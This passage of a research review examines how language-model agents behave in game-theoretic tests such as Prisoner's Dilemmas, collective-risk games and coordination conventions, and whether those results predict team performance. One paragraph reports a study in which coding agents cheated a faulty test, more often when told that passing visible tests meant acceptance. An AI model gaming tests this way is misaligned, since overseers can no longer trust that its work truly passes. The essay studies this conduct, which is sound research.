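Cobben and colleagues then changed how they presented the games. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories raised equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of good results by 10.6 points. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, the models chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time. In games where the players only had to make the same choice, the models succeeded 85% of the time. Shuffling the options lowered that rate by 10.5 points, because models tended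 to pick whichever option came first.

A model's rate of cooperation can differ greatly between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 75% and 59% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories in GT-HarmBench. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models four social dilemmas and instructed each model to maximise its own points. In these games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the other recent models defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, in about half of its games.

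These results need not conflict, because a model may be pursuing more than the payoffs in the story. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 gives the other player's payoff a weight of $w$ relative to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth $3 + 3w$ and defecting is worth 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $4w$ and defecting is worth $1 + w$. Cooperation is better in both cases if $w$ exceeds 1/3, so a model with moderate concern for the other player does not face a dilemma. A model instructed to maximise points loses that concern, or is at least being told to ignore it.

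Tests with identical payoffs can also give agents different goals. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, ran repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments in which agents aimed for the highest personal score, the highest team score, or both. Two of the three models cooperated most when they pursued both goals and played teammates as well as rivals. The goal and the set of opponents changed together, so the experiment does not separate their effects, but it does show that the payoff table alone would not have predicted the result.

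### Four ways to support cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues also tested arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile for self-interested players. They rescaled the payoffs so that 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for universal cooperation. Averaged over all pairings of models and all four dilemmas, the results were:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 |
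| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, with a record of that partner's past games | 0.32 |
| The same, plus records of earlier partners' games | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

The researchers proved that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of the record can all sustain cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Where the game repeats, this holds if further rounds are likely enough. The models, however, did far better with some of these mechanisms than with others.

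Adding the arrangements to the payoff table explains part of the ranking. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If a contract transfers 2 from a lone defector to the cooperator, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the best choice whatever the other player does. A mediator can cooperate for both players if both hand over their decision, and defect for a player who hands it over alone. Handing over the decision then never yields less than defecting. Repetition adds cooperative equilibria, but permanent defection is still an equilibrium, so the players must also expect the same equilibrium.

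This does not explain everything, since the models had to propose and vote on their own mediators and contracts, and some of their reactions to partners' records made little strategic sense. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. They also cooperated more when future encounters were less likely, even though a bad reputation should matter less then.

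With a fixed partner, raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference. This result is hard to interpret because grim trigger sustains cooperation in this game whenever the chance is at least 1/2, so a player that understood the incentive perfectly could cooperate throughout the tested range. Testing a value below 1/2, such as 0.3, would be more informative.

GT-HarmBench gives a different ranking. Its mediators raised the share of good results by 31 percentage points, and its contracts by only 3. In Chicken, contracts increased mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, because models told that the other party would swerve often drove straight on. A contract in GT-HarmBench was a paragraph added to the story about a binding agreement over actions, while in CoopEval it was a schedule of payments that changed the players' scores. A designer can't assume from either result that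 contracts work without checking what the agents will sign.

### When agents remember more

In repeated-game theory, history helps because players need some memory to reward and punish each other. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested how much history language models can use. They had copies of seven open models play four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round, and let the agents see between 0 and 80 past rounds, depending on the test condition.

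Agents often defected when given no history of past rounds, and a short history usually increased cooperation. As the history grew further, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when given two past rounds and 20.6% when given 80. In a trust game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51.2% to 9.5%.

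An agent with 80 rounds of history could ignore all but the last two and play as before. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single defection provokes retaliation, and that the record of both stays in the prompt and encourages more defection. When they replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, cooperation recovered substantially, so the length of the prompt was not the only problem. However, an agent that reciprocates would also cooperate more after reading that its partner had always cooperated, so the recovery is not evidence of a mistake in the agents' reasoning.

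Asking models for a move without written reasoning often reduced the decline in cooperation. Training Mistral-7B on reasoning about the long-term benefits in a public goods game also reduced it. When the model was given 80 rounds of history, this training raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate in general.

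Agents in long tasks accumulate long histories. For models that cooperate less as their history grows, a test lasting a few rounds would overstate how much they cooperate in long tasks, even if the payoffs in every round stayed the same.

### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

A model can also cooperate without responding to the payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 3,950 games of a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total at least 120 units, they keep what they have left. If not, they lose it all with probability $p$.

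Each player keeps 20 if everyone contributes an equal share of 20, and has an expected payoff of $40(1-p)$ if nobody contributes. Reaching the target therefore gives the group a higher expected payoff only if $p$ is above 1/2. Below 1/2, contributing nothing maximises the group's expected payoff.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. All except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even when there was no risk, although this lowered their own payoff and helped nobody. Strong risk aversion could explain contributing to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but it can't explain contributing when that chance is zero.

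Telling the agents that only their own final payoff mattered stopped most of the contributions at zero risk. Under this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost nothing at zero risk but still gave about 20 units at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from a low level at low risk to an equal share at high risk. When asked separately under the original prompt, three of the models could mostly identify which strategy earned more at each level of risk, yet their play hardly changed.

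The success rate does not show these differences. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 agents both reached the target every time, but the Grok agents kept contributing after the target was safe and finished with an average of 5 units, compared with 20 for Gemini. Qwen3-235B agents contributed 18 units on average but reached the target in only 2% of games, because most of them contributed nothing in the last round.

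Huynh and colleagues also paired each model with five scripted partners and computed the exact best response. The models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best response was the equal share, which they tended to contribute anyway. The models reacted to their partners, and some contributed less when others were generous, but risk had little effect on their play.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tested models on a centipede game, in which players take turns either to end the game with 75% of a pot or to pass. It used two versions with different final payoffs and found that most models' choices did not depend on the version. An analyst can work out a model's incentives from the payoffs, but has to change the payoffs and see whether the model's behaviour changes to learn whether it acts on those incentives.

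### Do game scores predict longer tasks?

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that they can. The study ran 41 open models through six economic games, each with two groups of five players. The same models then worked in teams on four scientific tasks, such as detecting faults in sensor data. Four teams in sequence analysed the data and wrote a report, sharing one computation budget. A language model graded each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

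Using 17,388 of these runs, the researchers estimated how the grades changed with each game measure, after accounting for model size and results on standard benchmarks. These are the changes for an increase of one standard deviation:

| Behaviour in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
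| Tokens taken from a shared pool for team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Contribution to a group's public good | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Extraction from a common resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| The same, when players can punish one another | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative behaviour in games robustly predicts the results. The table supports the weaker claim that games provide some information about the teams, but more cooperation does not consistently go with better work. For example, models that contributed more to the public good wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

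The large coefficients for quality are also hard to take literally on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that extract more without punishment probably extract more with it, and regression can give two such correlated measures large, opposite coefficients. The estimates may also be less certain than the paper's narrow intervals suggest, because the game measures differ only between the 41 models and the published formula has no term for other traits that runs of the same model share.

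Team production is the only game whose measure is associated in the same direction with all three grades, but taking fewer tokens is not always more cooperative, because players need tokens to do good work. By the game's formula, if all ten players take 6 tokens, both groups succeed and each player ends up with 14. If all take 5, both groups fail and each player ends up with −5. If all take 10, they waste tokens but both groups still succeed, and each player ends up with 10. A preference for cooperation is therefore only one possible explanation for the measure's negative association with the grades.

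Experiments that change a model's behaviour offer a stronger test than comparisons between models. Prompting models to think about what other players believed moved them closer to the best group outcome in the games. In the science tasks, similar prompts slightly improved completeness but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multiagent Coordination* reports more encouraging results for a method in which agents track how trustworthy and competent their partners seem. The method reduced lost payoff by 45–77% in economic games and improved performance by 3–29% in more realistic team tasks. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) found that the effect of giving agents different personalities depended on the task. Some of what helps in games therefore also helps in other tasks, but the size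 of the benefit has to be measured in those tasks.

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) gives a theoretical argument for trusting game theory. Kang proves that if agents in an infinitely repeated game update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule and eventually respond almost optimally to those beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Sampling a plausible guess about the others' strategies and responding well to it is enough, so the agents need not always choose the best action.

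The theorem requires each agent to begin by giving some probability to the way the others will actually play. It also excludes games in which every player would lose by committing to a single action. Matching pennies is excluded because a player that commits to heads always loses, while one that tosses a coin breaks even. The Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies because committing to defection guarantees a player at least the lowest payoff the other player could force on it.

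Kang reports that simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B fit the theory, including its prediction that agents looking only one round ahead reach equilibria of the stage game but miss those that depend on future rewards. The five-model study does not refute the theorem, since ten rounds may be too few for learning. But the theorem assumes that agents eventually act on the payoffs they compare, and the models in that study often failed to do so even when they had compared the payoffs correctly. Even if agents do act on them, a repeated game can have so many equilibria under the folk theorem that convergence to one leaves the outcome largely open.

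Liu and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 simulation of shared resources in which most groups of language models failed to sustain cooperation. Tonini and Galke cite work from the same period in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, nearly twice the human rate. These results suggest that generous play in a short game does not guarantee restraint in a long one, though they do not come from one controlled comparison.

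Longer tasks also come with detailed instructions, and a single line in those instructions can change how agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of accepted and rejected work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a line telling teams that a solution would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that line and an empty record, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

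A payoff table based only on the programming task would have omitted that line, although an analyst could treat it as part of the payoffs because it suggests that cheating will be rewarded. These figures show an influence that matrix games can miss, but they do not measure how inaccurate predictions from such games are, because none of the figures comes from a matrix game.

A direct test of transfer would give the same models one dilemma twice, first as a payoff table and then as a long task with the same incentives. Such studies seem scarce. Kumar and colleagues come close, but their games and science tasks pose different problems, and the grades measure the reports rather than the cooperation behind them. *Beyond Task Success* shows how to measure cooperation. It treats each run of a cooking task as a Markov game and records whether partners respond promptly and avoid duplicating work,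 as well as whether they finish the dish.

### A trivial table and an old convention

Some failures have little to do with conflicting incentives. When an ambulance approaches from behind on a two-lane road, the two drivers ahead need to move to the same side:

| | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| Move left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Move right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two drivers make way for an ambulance, neither is tempted to defect, and they can yield to either side as long as both choose the same one. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which require drivers to yield to the right, and another on Indian rules, which require them to yield to the left. In simulated road scenes, the two copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 cases (77.5%). Two copies without the extra training blocked it in 2 of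 40 (5%).

Two drivers who picked sides at random would fail half the time, so the trained models did worse than chance, even though each had learned a good rule. The table shows that two conventions are possible, but not which one an agent has learned.

Testing a model against a copy of itself would probably miss this problem, since both copies would follow the same rule. GT-HarmBench's main results come from such tests, and its average scores were 6 points lower when different models played each other. The driving experiment used an old model and deliberately opposed rules, so 77.5% is not an estimate of how often deployed systems will clash. The experiment does show that an agent's training can matter more than its incentives, even in a game that any players could solve by talking briefly beforehand.

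### Why the rows are hard to list

To build an empirical game from language models, an analyst has to decide what each row represents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the code that writes the model's prompts, manages its memory and calls its tools. An agent has a single policy and can be a row once the developer has fixed the model, the harness and how randomly the model samples its words, so the model's name alone does not identify a row.

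That row has far too many alternatives to list. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that sees up to three past rounds can face 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 situations, which allows $2^{85}$, or about $4 \times 10^{25}$, deterministic strategies. An agent that sees 80 rounds can face more than $10^{48}$ situations. A developer can reach many of these strategies by rewriting the prompt but cannot choose freely among them, and nobody can tell from the text which strategy a new prompt will produce. In the collective-risk game, deleting two phrases that hinted at an equal split raised Qwen3-235B's average contribution from about 18 units to 35.

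An estimated matrix covers only the models and prompts that were tested, which weakens any claim to have found an equilibrium. When Tewolde and colleagues let more successful models spread through a simulated population, payoffs rose to at least 99% of the cooperative level under repetition, mediators and contracts. This is good evidence that cooperation can survive competition among those six models with those prompts. But a user could write a new prompt to exploit cooperative agents, and the simulation has no row for it. Searching for better prompts, like training a new policy against fixed opponents, can reveal a profitable deviation but cannot prove that none exists.

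The ranking also depends on which rows the matrix includes. Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation with their five models. With six agents in the population, it favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least. With 30, it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. These winners were stable under several checks, but not when the researchers removed one of the models.

Adding prompts quickly increases the number of games needed to fill the matrix. Fifteen models form 120 pairings, counting each model with itself, and four prompts for each model would make 1,830. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calculates that detecting a modest difference in skill from wins and losses takes at least 356 games per pairing, or about 650,000 games for all 1,830 pairings. Its own experiment used 10 to 18 games per pairing and pooled the results for each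 model. The audit also found that the harness can corrupt the data. In an auction, backup code for reading the models' replies had overwritten between 1% and 11% of the bids recorded for three of the models.

Finally, a row of the matrix may disappear because a provider withdraws the model it represents. When Cobben and colleagues repeated part of their experiment to check its stability, they could rerun only 13 of the 15 models, because the providers had withdrawn Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro.
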